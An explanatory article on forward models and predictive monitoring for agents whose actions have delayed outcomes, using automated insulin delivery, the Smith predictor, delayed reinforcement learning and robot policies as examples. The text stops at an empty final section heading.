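# Predictive monitoring of learned agents whose actions have slow outcomes

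## What is an action-to-outcome delay, and what does a forward model add?

Predictive monitoring uses a model to forecast where an automated agent's actions are leading, so that a person or another program can respond before the results arrive. It matters when outcomes are slow, as when a pump delivers insulin or a language model edits a file early in a long programming job, and minutes or hours pass before anyone can tell whether the action was good. The action-to-outcome delay is the time between an action and the moment its result becomes observable.

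Automated insulin delivery is an example of such a setup. People with type 1 diabetes depend on insulin from outside the body to lower their blood glucose. Many wear a glucose sensor under the skin and an insulin pump, with an algorithm that uses the sensor's readings to set the pump. The system is whatever the agent acts on, in this case the person's body (control engineers call it the "plant"). Its state is everything that affects what happens next, including the glucose in the blood, the last meal, and any insulin the body has not yet absorbed. A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, here sensor readings into infusion rates. A learned policy is produced by training rather than written by hand. The controller chooses the actions sent to the system, and it may simply run the policy. A monitor is separate from the controller. It tracks the agent and the system, and can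 raise an alarm or trigger an intervention. A forward model predicts later states of the system from its present state and the actions taken, and either the controller or the monitor can use one.

Even the fastest insulin formulations take 10 to 30 minutes to start acting and one to two hours to reach their strongest glucose-lowering effect, according to *Glucagon enhances subcutaneous insulin absorption*, a report on experiments in pigs. *Faster insulin action is associated with improved glycaemic outcomes*, an analysis of adults who spent 12 weeks on automated insulin delivery, reports a peak effect at 79 minutes. At that delay, extra insulin that a pump gives at noon has its strongest effect at about 1:20 p.m.

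### Late observations, late actions, late outcomes

The loop has another delay besides that hour and twenty minutes. The sensor sits in the fluid between the cells, and glucose takes time to get there from the blood, with a lag of 5 to 15 minutes according to the review *Coming of age*. This is an observation delay, because information about the state arrives late. Insulin causes an action delay, because it has to seep from under the skin into the blood before the system responds. Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026) define both delays with a single number k in *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. With an observation delay of k steps, the agent at time t sees the state from time t − k. With an action delay of k steps, the action it picks at time t takes effect at t + k.

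An outcome delay is the time the system itself takes to produce the result that matters, and it can be long even if the sensor and pump are instantaneous. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy* (Resi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) mentions that high glucose after meals is associated with macrosomia, an unusually large baby, and the birth may be months away.

A dose of insulin acts gradually over hours, not all at once after k steps, so it does not exactly fit the definition of action delay. Liotet's doctoral thesis, *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), covers such cases with a broader model in which one action affects several later transitions of the system.

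Late observations and late actions pose the same problem. Suppose the delay is k = 3 steps and an agent needs an action for time 10. If its observations are late, it chooses at time 10, knowing the state at time 7 and the three actions it has sent since. If its actions are late, it has to choose at time 7, but it has the same information, because it knows the current state and the three actions still waiting in the queue. Liotet credits this result to Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003), who also showed that the two delays add up, so three steps of one and two of the other can be treated as five of either. Sintes and colleagues prove the equivalence for teams of cooperating agents and tasks of any length, provided that the agents start with the same information in both cases. In their experiments, however, standard algorithms had more trouble learning with delayed actions than with delayed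 observations.

A forward model accounts for both delays. It starts from the last observed state and applies the actions sent since then to estimate the state that the next action will affect. The sensor and the insulin are still slow, but the agent no longer treats an old reading as current.

Liotet considers the case where an agent's reward, the score it trains on, arrives late, and concludes that this mostly slows learning. A trained policy doesn't need a reward to act. Late harm is more serious, because the chance to prevent it can pass before anyone sees it. A forward model can predict the harm earlier, but only to the extent that the present state and the coming actions already determine the outcome. If the person eats an unannounced meal half an hour from now, a forecast based only on glucose and insulin will miss the resulting rise in glucose.

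### What the forward model computes

Written out, a forward model is a function F such that

x(t) ≈ F(x(t − d), u(t − d), …, u(t − 1)),

where x is the state, u the action and d the delay. To look past the present, one feeds in the planned actions as well and runs F for some further steps. The number of steps is the horizon.

Suppose a sensor that runs ten minutes behind shows 120 mg/dL, and glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute. The true value is then about 100, and if the trend continues, it will reach 70, the usual threshold for low glucose, in another fifteen minutes. A forward model uses the pump's record as well as the trend. If the pump gave a large dose forty minutes ago, most of that dose's effect is still to come, and glucose will fall faster. Because the model's inputs include the pump's actions, it can also predict the same half hour with the pump switched off and compare the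 two courses of action.

The state is rarely fully visible. No sensor in the loop measures unabsorbed insulin, so the algorithm has to estimate it from past doses. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes an agent's situation in similar terms. The agent acts, the hidden state changes, and the agent receives a partial observation. Machine-learning researchers call a learned model of this kind a "world model", although the team found no consensus on the term's exact meaning.

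Neuroscientists also use forward models to explain how animals move fast with slow nerves. Tanaka, Ishikawa and colleagues (2020) report in *The Cerebro-Cerebellum as a Locus of Forward Model* that visual signals reach the parietal cortex about 80 milliseconds after the event. Nerve conduction alone takes about 10 milliseconds in a shrew and 100 in an elephant. Tanaka and colleagues note that, in control engineering, delayed feedback is known to make a system oscillate once the delay is about as long as the system's response time. In their account, the cerebellum combines the late sensory signal with a copy of the motor command to compute where the body is now.

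Insulin dosing can become unstable in the same way. If a controller doses for a high glucose reading, then doses again ten minutes later because the reading is still high, two doses will take effect where one was enough. *Glucagon enhances subcutaneous insulin absorption* reports that aggressive dosing against the early rise after a meal leads to more frequent and more severe glucose lows later. The Smith predictor, a controller design from 1957, avoids such overcorrection by acting on a prediction of the current state instead of the out-of-date reading.

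### Waiting, judging by a proxy, or predicting

Instead of predicting an outcome, a monitor can wait for it. Waiting gives the true answer and needs no model, so it is the sensible choice when a late correction works as well as an early one. With low glucose, a late correction is worse because the person may already be confused or unconscious by the time the outcome is clear.

Another way is to judge by a proxy, an early measurement that stands in for the later outcome (statisticians call it a surrogate). HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months, lets doctors judge diabetes treatment without waiting years for complications. Resi and colleagues treat it only as a secondary measure in pregnancy. Average glucose can look fine while glucose runs high after meals, and those peaks are associated with large babies. Pregnancy also lowers HbA1c by speeding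 up the turnover of red blood cells, so the proxy can improve for reasons unrelated to the child.

Predicting the state also starts from early measurements, but feeds them into a model of how the system works, along with the doses that have been given but have not yet taken effect. The drawback is that somebody has to build the model, and it may be wrong.

### Counting the minutes

Whether a forecast arrives early enough is a matter of addition. The effective delay is the time from an action until a correction prompted by its forecast result takes effect:

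effective delay = time to gather evidence + time to compute + time to decide and for the correction to work.

Suppose an action's outcome becomes visible after 60 minutes, but the harm becomes irreversible at minute 40. The forward model needs 5 minutes of evidence and 1 minute of computing.

| Response | Evidence | Computing | Deciding and correcting | Effective delay | Against minute 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
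| Wait for the outcome, 10-minute correction | 60 | 0 | 10 | 70 | 30 too late |
| Forecast, 10-minute correction | 5 | 1 | 10 | 16 | 24 to spare |
| Forecast, 40-minute correction | 5 | 1 | 40 | 46 | 6 too late |

The lead time, the interval between the warning and the event, is 54 minutes for both corrections. The slow correction takes six minutes longer than that, so even a perfectly accurate forecast comes too late to be useful. A better model would not help, and a faster computer would save at most one minute. A quicker correction would help, as would a check before the action goes out. The quick correction leaves 24 minutes to spare, so the monitor could gather evidence until minute 29 before issuing a warning, and a forecast from 29 minutes of data will usually be better than one from five.

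Observation delay adds to the time needed to collect evidence. If a sensor runs ten minutes behind, five minutes' worth of data takes fifteen minutes to collect, and the total rises from 16 minutes to 26. Action delay adds to the time a correction takes to work, and forecasting can't shorten that delay. *The 'Designer' Artificial Pancreas*, a review of current devices, identifies slow insulin action as the main limit on most fully automated systems, with sensor lag making the problem worse.

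In the example, a correction must have worked by minute 40. The point of no return, after which no available intervention can prevent the bad outcome, comes earlier because an intervention takes time to work. It is minute 30 for the 10-minute correction and minute 0 for the 40-minute one. A deadline found by trying out interventions already accounts for the correction time, so that time should not be subtracted again. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) found the deadline this way for a robot arm that carries loose objects on a flat plate at top speed. They replayed each failed run with an emergency stop halfway through, checked whether the object still fell, and kept halving the interval until they found the last moment at which stopping saved it. For the physical robot, they repeated the run and the stop on the robot itself.

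How late a failing run can still be rescued depends on the remedy as much as on the robot. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the full state of simulated robots at regular checkpoints and restarted them several times from each one. They called a checkpoint recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least one half. In one test condition, 14 of 66 failed runs had a recoverable checkpoint when the robot carried on as before, and 34 did when it could also use a short scripted recovery move. In other conditions the scripted move lowered the chance of success, so a remedy can also make the last recoverable point earlier.

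On a robot, the total delay can be a second or less. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated household robot whose policy commits to 50 actions at a time without a new observation. In an example episode, an object slips in the gripper at step 15 and the monitor raises an alarm at step 20. The policy needs about 286 milliseconds to compute new actions, which the paper schedules as three steps of 100 milliseconds, so the new actions start at step 23. Without the monitor, the policy would not receive a new observation until step 50. The paper's "effective delay" is narrower than the total delay described above because it runs only from the alarm to the first usable new action. It leaves out the five steps between the slip and the alarm, and the time the new actions need to rescue the object. According to the paper, "even a correct warning cannot recover the episode" if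 too few of the old actions remain to replace.

### Steering and interrupting

A controller uses forecasts continuously. Model predictive control, one of the pump algorithms in the review *From algorithm to alarm*, sets the insulin rate that minimises the gap between predicted and desired glucose over a period, and recalculates it as new readings come in. A monitor uses forecasts only to decide whether to interrupt. Pumps can do this too. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* divides the methods for reducing background insulin into those that react when the sensor detects low glucose and those that react when low glucose is predicted.

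Forecast errors affect a controller and a monitor differently. A forecast that is 10 mg/dL too high makes the controller set a slightly wrong dose, which it can adjust at the next reading. The same error has no effect on a monitor when glucose is far from the threshold, but near the threshold it can make the monitor miss a low.

Stopping the pump is also a slow correction, since insulin already under the skin keeps working. Sugar works faster, and the two can be used together. Pinsker, Bartee and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Necessitates Less Carbohydrate Supplementation to Rescue Hypoglycemia*, observed ten adults for 20 hours on a system that suspends insulin when it predicts a low. Of the 59 suspensions, 7 involved rescue carbohydrate, with a median dose of 9 grams, compared with the 15 to 20 grams that guidelines recommend. The study is too small and short to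 establish how many lows the suspensions averted, but the smaller dose is what one would expect if the insulin was suspended before the sugar was taken.

A forecast has no effect until a person or system acts on it. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026), which is about language-model agents, defines prediction and intervention separately. A predictive monitor takes the record of inputs and outputs so far and returns the probability that a given pattern, such as a broken rule, appears within the next k steps. An intervening monitor changes the agent's next input or output to make that pattern less likely. If a system only predicts, the time a person takes to respond adds to the delay. For example, if a glucose alarm goes off at three in the morning and the pump does nothing more, the delay includes the time it takes someone to wake up and find the sugar.

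## How does a controller use a forward model to act on current conditions?

The simplest forecast a controller can use only counts the actions that are still on their way. Suppose a machine's position x changes at each step by whatever push u the controller sent three steps earlier:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t − 3).

The machine starts at 0 with no pushes under way, and it should reach 10. The controller pushes by half the remaining distance, u = 0.5 × (10 − x). Without the delay, this would halve the distance at every step. With the delay, x stays at 0 through step 3, so the controller sends four pushes of 5, which total 20, twice the distance needed.

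A controller with a forward model adds the three pending pushes to x before it applies the same rule. At step 1 the position is still 0, but a push of 5 is pending, so the controller applies the rule as if the position were 5 and sends a push of only 2.5.

| Step | Push, no prediction | x, no prediction | Push, with prediction | x, with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
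| 2 | 5 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.31 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0.16 | 7.5 |
| 6 | −2.5 | 15 | 0.08 | 8.75 |
| 7 | −5 | 20 | 0.04 | 9.38 |
| 8 | −6.25 | 22.5 | 0.02 | 9.69 |

Without prediction, x peaks at 22.5. The controller is already trying to lower x by then, but its corrections also take effect late, so x drops to −5 at step 15 and climbs to 27.8 at step 22. The swings keep growing. With prediction, x goes to 5, 7.5, then 8.75, and never passes 10. It still first moves at step 4, because a forecast can't shorten the action delay.

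Lowering the rule's gain, the 0.5 that sets how strongly it responds to a given error, would also prevent the overshoot. Without prediction, x stays below 10 only if the gain is about 0.105 or less. At a gain of 0.1, x doesn't pass 9.5 until step 21, while the predicting controller gets there at step 8. The forward model is useful here because it lets the controller respond strongly without overshooting.

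### The Smith predictor

The Smith predictor makes this correction in a more general form. The controller runs two copies of the forward model and feeds both the same actions that it sends to the real system. One copy includes the delay and the other leaves it out. The controller then acts on

corrected feedback = measured output − delayed model output + undelayed model output.

In the example, the two copies differ by the three pushes still on their way, so the formula adds those pushes to x. If the model is exact and nothing disturbs the machine, the delayed copy equals the measurement and the two cancel. If the delayed copy and the measurement differ, the difference stays in the feedback, and the controller can respond to whatever the model missed. Without the measurement, the controller would have only the model's output to act on.

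The algebra is short, and Wafi (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*, gives it in full. Control engineers describe each component by a transfer function, which multiplies the component's input to give its output. Let G be the system without its delay, T the pure delay, K the controller, R the target, U the action and Y the measured output. The real system then gives Y = GTU. With an exact model, the corrected feedback is

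Y − GTU + GU = GU.

The controller acts on the gap between the target and this feedback, so U = K(R − GU), which rearranges to U = KR/(1 + KG). Putting that into Y = GTU gives

Y = [KG/(1 + KG)] × T × R.

Without the predictor, the result would be KGT/(1 + KGT) times R. The denominator, which determines whether the loop settles or oscillates, would then contain the delay. The predictor removes the delay from the denominator and leaves it only as a factor on the whole response. An engineer can therefore design K as if the system had no delay, and the output will match that of the delay-free design, but later. In the example, a machine with no delay would reach 5, 7.5 and 8.75 at steps 1, 2 and 3, and the delayed machine reaches them at steps 4, 5 and 6.

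The formula assumes that the system starts from rest, and it describes only how the output follows the target. Wafi warns that part of the loop can be unstable even when the formula is stable, because terms that cancel in the formula still exist in the machine. This matters most for systems that are unstable without control, such as a pole balanced on end. An inexact model also brings some of the delay back into the loop. K does not have to be a hand-written rule. Wafi trains a policy in a simulation without delay and adds the predictor only when deploying it.

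### Remembering the actions or estimating the state

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, and its standard algorithms assume that the current state contains everything relevant to the next action. A delay breaks that assumption. In the example, an agent that sees x = 0 at step 1 can't tell whether a push of 5 is on its way.

One remedy is to add the missing information to the state. The augmented state consists of the last observed state and the actions chosen since, which in the example is the list x(t), u(t − 3), u(t − 2), u(t − 1). Liotet traces this idea to work from 1987 and 1992. The agent needs no forward model because it can learn from experience what the pending actions will do. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) explains that the augmented problem keeps the optimal solution of the delayed one and that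 standard algorithms can work on it unchanged.

The number of augmented states grows exponentially with the delay. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) writes the set of augmented states as S × A^m, which combines every state with every possible sequence of m pending actions. With 100 states and 4 actions, a delay of 3 steps gives 100 × 4³ = 6,400 combinations. A delay of 10 steps gives more than 100 million, most of which the agent will never meet in training. When actions are continuous, such as motor torques, each step of delay adds one full action to the list of pending actions, and learning needs more experience as the list grows.

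The other remedy is to give the policy an estimate of the present state, called a belief. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) defines the belief as the probability of each possible present state, given the augmented state. The agent computes it by running a one-step forward model once for each step of delay. The policy's input then stays the same size however long the delay is. If the system is deterministic and the model is exact, the belief is a single state, like the corrected x in the example.

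A belief computed one step at a time has its own weakness, compounding error, because each predicted state is the input for the next. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) proposes a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, that predicts all the missing states at once. The paper tests it on simulated walking robots with delays of 8, 32 and 128 steps. These are the scores for a two-legged walker, where 0 matches random actions and 1 matches a standard algorithm trained without delay:

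| Method | 8 steps | 32 steps | 128 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm on the augmented state | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| BPQL, an augmentation method designed for delays | 1.07 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| DATS, a step-by-step belief | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Direct belief | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

With a delay of 8 steps, the better augmentation method performs as well as with no delay, but at 128 steps it loses almost all of its performance. Performance declines more slowly with the direct belief, which also takes about 4 milliseconds to compute at every delay. The step-by-step belief takes 1 millisecond at the shortest delay and 15 at the longest.

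The ranking varies by task. On a one-legged hopper with a delay of 32 steps, BPQL scored 0.89 and the direct belief 0.68, and at 128 steps no method scored above 0.20. The belief methods also had the advantage of training their estimators beforehand on recorded runs without delay. When the direct estimator learned from scratch during the delayed task, its score on the walker at 32 steps fell from 0.64 to 0.09. So the belief approach works well at long delays if good recordings of the system are already available.

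### When the delay varies

Over a wireless network, one observation may arrive after 20 milliseconds and the next after 200. The agent then needs to know how many of its actions an observation already reflects. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020) includes a fixed number of recent actions in the state, along with the current observation delay and the current action delay. A simpler fix is to hold every observation until the maximum possible delay has passed. This makes the delay constant, but the agent no longer benefits from observations that arrive early.

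With random delays, observations can also arrive out of order. If each observation shows the complete state, the agent can ignore an old one that arrives after a newer one. But a camera image shows only part of the state, and an older image may contain something that the newer one doesn't. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (Karamzade, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the agent therefore inserts a late image at the time the camera took it and reruns a learned world model from there to the present, using the model's prediction alone for any step whose image is still missing. The recomputation grows in proportion to the longest delay.

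They compared the belief method with two common shortcuts on four simulated robot-arm tasks, each limited to 50 steps. The first shortcut was to send empty actions until a new image arrived. With delays of 0 to 5 steps, this always closed a drawer but almost never completed the other three tasks. The second shortcut was to treat the latest image as current. Its success rates were 69 to 100 percent at short delays. With delays of around 20 steps, it reached a target position in 25 percent of attempts and slid a plate into place in 5 percent, compared with 100 and 45 percent for the belief method. It still closed the drawer every time, presumably because a drawer stays where it is until the arm touches it.

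### Planning over a horizon

The controllers so far use the forward model to find the present state and then apply a fixed rule or policy. Model predictive control, which some insulin pumps run, uses it to choose the action as well. At each step, an optimiser runs candidate sequences of future actions through the model and gives each a cost, for example

cost = sum over the horizon of [(target − predicted x)² + λ × (change in u)²],

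where λ sets the penalty for abrupt changes. The controller sends only the first action of the cheapest sequence before it plans again from a new measurement, which corrects some of the prediction error.

Chemical plants and oil refineries have used the method since the 1980s. It suits them because the optimiser can keep its plan within limits, such as how far a valve opens. Suppose the machine in the example can push by at most 4 per step. With λ = 0 and a horizon of six steps, the best plan is to push 4, 4 and then 2, which takes x to 4, 8 and 10 at steps 4, 5 and 6. The model already includes the pending pushes, so this controller needs no separate Smith predictor, but its horizon must be longer than the delay. With a horizon of only three steps, no candidate push would change the predicted x, so the optimiser could not choose between them.

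### Predictors for nonlinear machines

Pending pushes simply add up in the example. On a robot arm they don't, because the effect of a torque depends on the arm's position and speed when the torque arrives. Predictor feedback extends the idea to such systems. If κ is a control law that works without delay, X the state and D the delay, the controller sends

U(t) = κ(P(t)), where P(t) = X(t) + ∫ f(P(θ), U(θ)) dθ, with θ running from t − D to t.

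Here f gives the rate of change of the state, and the integral adds up the effects of all the actions still on their way. With an exact model, P(t) equals X(t + D), the state at the moment the new action arrives. Because P appears on both sides of the equation, a computer usually has to solve it by repeated approximation, and do it again for every new action.

In *Neural Operators for Predictor Feedback Control of Nonlinear Delay Systems*, Bhan, Qin and colleagues (2024) train a neural network to give the solution directly. A neural operator is a network that maps one function to another, in this case the recent history of actions to the predicted path of the arm. They trained several on 250,000 simulated samples of a five-joint arm with a half-second delay. The best took 0.31 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 8.89 milliseconds for a single iteration of the numerical method. The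 arm remained stable in all 25 test runs, but its average tracking error roughly doubled, from 0.52 to 1.01. This is consistent with their proof, which shows that the arm settles close to its target, though not exactly on it, if the network's error is small enough and the arm starts within a certain region.

A saving of 9 milliseconds is small compared with a delay of 500 milliseconds, but speed matters when the controller has to recompute the prediction every few milliseconds. *Sampling-Horizon Neural Operator Predictors for Nonlinear Control under Delayed Inputs* (Bhan, Quawas and colleagues, 2026) simulates a six-joint arm with a delay of 0.2 seconds and measurements that arrive at random intervals of 20 to 100 milliseconds. The numerical predictor takes about 25 milliseconds, which is longer than the shortest interval, while the neural operator takes about 1 millisecond.

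Their paper describes two designs. In one, the network predicts the arm's whole path up to the next measurement, which requires evenly spaced measurements. In the other, the network predicts only the state one delay ahead, and the controller computes the rest of the path from the equations of motion. This allows irregular measurements, but any error in the network's prediction can grow until the next measurement arrives, so the network has to be more accurate.

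### A test on a soft robot arm

Soft robots are hard to predict because they bend along their whole length and engineers rarely have accurate equations for them. *Learning-based Delay Compensation for Enhanced Control of Assistive Soft Robots* (Mompó Alepuz, Papageorgiou and Tolu, 2025) uses a real arm made of two flexible modules, which six motors move by pulling cables. A magnetic tracker measures the position and orientation of the tip 50 times a second. The delay from command to movement is 0.14 seconds, or seven control steps.

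The predictor learns while the arm is running. It uses the tip's measured pose, its estimated velocity and the recent motor commands to predict how far the tip will move during the next 0.14 seconds. After those 0.14 seconds, the tracker shows where the tip went, and the algorithm uses this to update the predictor. The controller adds the predicted movement to the measured position and otherwise works as before.

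The arm had to follow a circle with a radius of 5 centimetres, taking about 12.6 seconds per turn. The team ran the test at low, medium and high gain, with one controller setting at two times its low value for medium and three times for high. They kept 20 successful runs for each version of the predictor at each gain, discarding runs spoiled by computer lag or outside disturbances. The table gives the typical (root mean square) distance between the arm's tip and the circle over the last three turns, for the version of the predictor that compresses the command history.

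| Gain | Without predictor | With predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 21.6 mm | 20.9 mm | not significant |
| Medium | 14.4 mm | 8.3 mm | 42% |
| High | 27.6 mm | 9.9 mm | 64% |

At low gain, the arm lagged behind the circle because the controller responded weakly, and a better estimate of the tip's position hardly helped. Without the predictor, raising the gain improved tracking at first and then made it worse, as the worked example suggests. The predictor prevented most of this loss of accuracy at high gain.

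The paper's headline improvement of 64 percent is measured against a gain that nobody would choose without a predictor. Medium gain was best both with and without a predictor, so 42 percent is the fairer measure of the benefit, and still a large improvement for a model that started with no equations for the delayed motion. However, the arm was tested on a slow, smooth circle, which is easier to predict than a person pushing against it. A predictor that used only three past commands tracked as well as one that used all seven, probably because neighbouring commands are nearly alike on such a path.

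### Robots that move while the policy computes

In many current robots, the policy causes the delay. A vision-language-action model computes a batch of movements from camera images and a written instruction, which can take tens or hundreds of milliseconds. If the robot keeps moving in the meantime, the new movements are planned from a position it has already left.

*VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this with the same addition as in the worked example. If the robot is at s₁ when the computation starts and will make movements a₁ and a₂ before it finishes, the policy receives s₃ = s₁ + a₁ + a₂ as the robot's position. Existing policies relied much more on the image than on the position, so the team also trained them on old images paired with later positions and the movements that fit those positions. In tests on real robots, reaction time fell by a factor of up to 11.8 compared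 with a robot that finishes one batch of movements before computing the next. Most of that gain comes from computing while moving, and the prediction keeps the movements accurate.

The delay a controller has to correct for depends on where the computer is. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) estimates this delay for one widely used family of policies at 50 control steps a second. The estimate is less than one step with a datacentre chip beside the robot, one step with a consumer graphics card, and 13 steps with a slow cloud server on a 4G connection.

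Agouzoul also compares VLASH with three other remedies. In two-dimensional physics simulations with a delay of 8 steps, a policy that ignored the delay solved fewer than 40 percent of the tasks. The best remedy, A2C2, solved more than 90 percent, and VLASH solved fewer than A2C2. VLASH's training also had to match the expected delay. Training it for delays of up to 15 steps improved its success rate at delays of 6 steps or more, but lowered it by nearly 10 percentage points at short delays. On simulated household tasks with a delay of 20 steps, VLASH succeeded about 56 percent of the time and the uncorrected policy 10 to 12 percent. The 56 percent is an upper bound, because VLASH received the robot's true future position in this test instead of a prediction.

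A2C2 adds a small network that adjusts the slow policy's planned movement at every control step, using the newest observation rather than a prediction of the robot's position. Adding up pending movements predicts where the robot will be, but if someone moves the cup after the camera takes its picture, only a new picture will show the change.

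## How much delay remains when the model is perfect?

Even if the forward model gives the right next state for every state and action, and the right delay, the controller still can't make an action take effect sooner or predict that someone will move the cup.

### The correction still takes time to arrive

Suppose the machine in the worked example has settled at x = 10, and a knock moves it to 14 at step 20. The predicting controller responds at once with pushes of −2, −1 and −0.5, but x stays at 14 through step 23 before falling to 12, 11 and 10.5.

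Wafi derives the general formula. With an exact model, a disturbance D added to the output produces

Y = D − [KG/(1 + KG)] × T × D.

The second term is the controller's correction, which is still delayed by T. Until the delay has passed, the disturbance appears in the output at full size. A controller can start correcting earlier only if it gets information about the disturbance in advance.

The delay also leaves the start of a run uncontrolled. In *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation*, Liotet, Maran and colleagues (2022) trained policies for simulated robots with a delay of five steps. Each run began with a few random actions, because the delayed policy needed a history to work from. On a two-legged runner the policy did much worse than one without delay, and on a swimming robot it did slightly better. They suggest that the random actions caused both results, by leaving the runner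 on its head and perhaps by giving the swimmer some speed.

### Disturbances during the delay

Let the state follow

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + effect of the action + w(t),

where w is a random disturbance with mean zero and standard deviation σ, independent at each step. A deviation fades if a is below 1 and grows if a is above 1. Applying the formula d times gives the state one delay ahead:

x(t+d) = a^d·x(t) + effect of the pending actions + w(t+d−1) + a·w(t+d−2) + … + a^(d−1)·w(t).

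An exact model gets the first two terms right. Its best guess for every future disturbance is zero, so the remaining terms are the forecast error. The disturbances are independent, so their variances add:

error variance = σ² × (1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2(d−1))).

The table gives the standard deviation of the error in multiples of σ.

| Delay in steps | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
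| 5 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.75 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 3.16 | 5.22 |
| 20 | 2.28 | 4.47 | 14.5 |

At a = 0.9 the error never exceeds 2.3σ, because old disturbances fade as new ones arrive. At a = 1 the error grows with the square root of the delay, and at a = 1.1 it grows exponentially.

The same numbers limit control. A controller can choose its action so that the predictable part of x(t+d) equals the target, but x will still miss by the forecast error. *Mean-Covariance Steering of a Linear Stochastic System with Input Delay* (Velho, Bonalli and colleagues, 2023) proves this for linear systems with any number of state variables and a constant action delay. The proof splits the state into a part that the controller could still influence one delay ago and the noise that has entered since. No control can reduce the noise part, so it sets a minimum variance. The paper also proves that a controller can get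 as close to this minimum as desired if it could fully steer the system without delay or noise. The proof allows any control that uses only past information, so the same limit applies to neural networks and hand-written rules. *Stabilization and Optimal Control of Interconnected SDE* (2024) finds a similar minimum variance when the delay comes from a second physical process, described by a partial differential equation.

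As an example of the floor, suppose insulin takes effect all at once after an hour, and glucose drifts at random by about 3 mg/dL every five minutes (a = 1). Over the twelve steps of the delay, the drift adds up to a standard deviation of 3 × √12, or about 10 mg/dL. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a controller that must keep glucose above 70 at least 97.5 percent of the time has to aim for about 91. A better model wouldn't lower that target, but insulin that acted in half an hour would lower it to about 85.

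Only unforeseen disturbances count towards the floor. The textbook *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control* (Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin, 1997) divides a future state in the same way, into a part computed from the present state and the effect of future inputs. Its standard predictor omits the second part, on the assumption that nothing is yet known about those inputs. If the person announces a meal, most of its effect becomes predictable, and only the error in the carbohydrate estimate remains as noise.

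Seron and colleagues also show that a long horizon can make a forecast pointless. In a stable system, the effect of the present state fades over time. At a = 0.9, only 12 percent of today's deviation is left after 20 steps, so the forecast is close to the long-run average whatever the sensor reading.

### Unstable systems and sensor errors

In an unstable system, forecasts also amplify measurement errors, even when the model is exact. At a = 1.1, an error of 1 in the measured state becomes an error of 2.6 in a ten-step forecast. In control theory, this amplification implies a limit on the whole loop.

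Let p be the growth rate, meaning that a small deviation grows as e^(pt) if nobody corrects it, and let τ be the total delay. The complementary sensitivity measures how strongly a sensor error shows up in the system's real movement. It depends on how fast the error oscillates, and its peak is the amplification at the worst frequency. For any controller that keeps the system stable,

peak of the complementary sensitivity ≥ e^(pτ).

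If pτ = 1, the peak is at least 2.7, so at the worst frequency, a sensor error that swings by 1 millimetre makes the machine swing by at least 2.7 millimetres. If pτ = 3, the minimum is 20 millimetres. The minimum doubles each time the delay increases by the amount of time a deviation takes to double.

Leong and Doyle (2016) give a short proof in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*. In the notation of the Smith predictor, the complementary sensitivity is C = KGT/(1 + KGT), where K now includes any predictor. These transfer functions take a complex number s as input.

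1. At s = p the unstable system's G is infinite, so C equals 1 whatever the controller does.
2. The delay T equals e^(−pτ) at s = p, so C/T equals e^(pτ) there.
3. If the loop is stable, C/T reaches its largest size at some real frequency of oscillation, so it must be at least e^(pτ) at one of them.
4. A pure delay shifts an oscillation in time without changing its size. C is therefore as large as C/T at that frequency.

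Because the predictor is part of K, no forecast can lower the limit.

Leong and Doyle apply the result to a person balancing a stick on one hand, with a typical reaction delay of 0.3 seconds. Short sticks fall faster. If the stick weighs little compared with the arm, their formula gives a minimum amplification of about 2.6 for a 1.5-metre stick and about 20 for a 15-centimetre pencil. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, which they consider unrealistically fast, the minimum for the pencil would drop to about 7.

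The minimum also depends on where the person looks. The minimum of 2.6 assumes that they watch a point at least two-thirds of the way up the long stick. If they can see only a point one-third of the way up, the minimum rises to about 15, because the stick can swing while that point appears to stand still. Placing the sensor better can therefore help more than shortening the delay.

Real loops also have to limit their response to fast sensor noise, which makes the limit on performance stricter. Suppose that pτ = 1 and that the loop must reduce errors oscillating faster than p radians per second to at most 71 percent of their size. A formula in Seron and colleagues' textbook then gives a peak of at least 10, compared with 2.7 without that requirement.

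The proof of the e^(pτ) limit covers linear systems with linear controllers. *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (2021) gives a closely related bound under the same condition. A neural-network policy is nonlinear, so the limit applies only approximately, for small movements around a steady state where the policy responds almost linearly. The disturbance floor does not require a linear controller.

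### The point of no return

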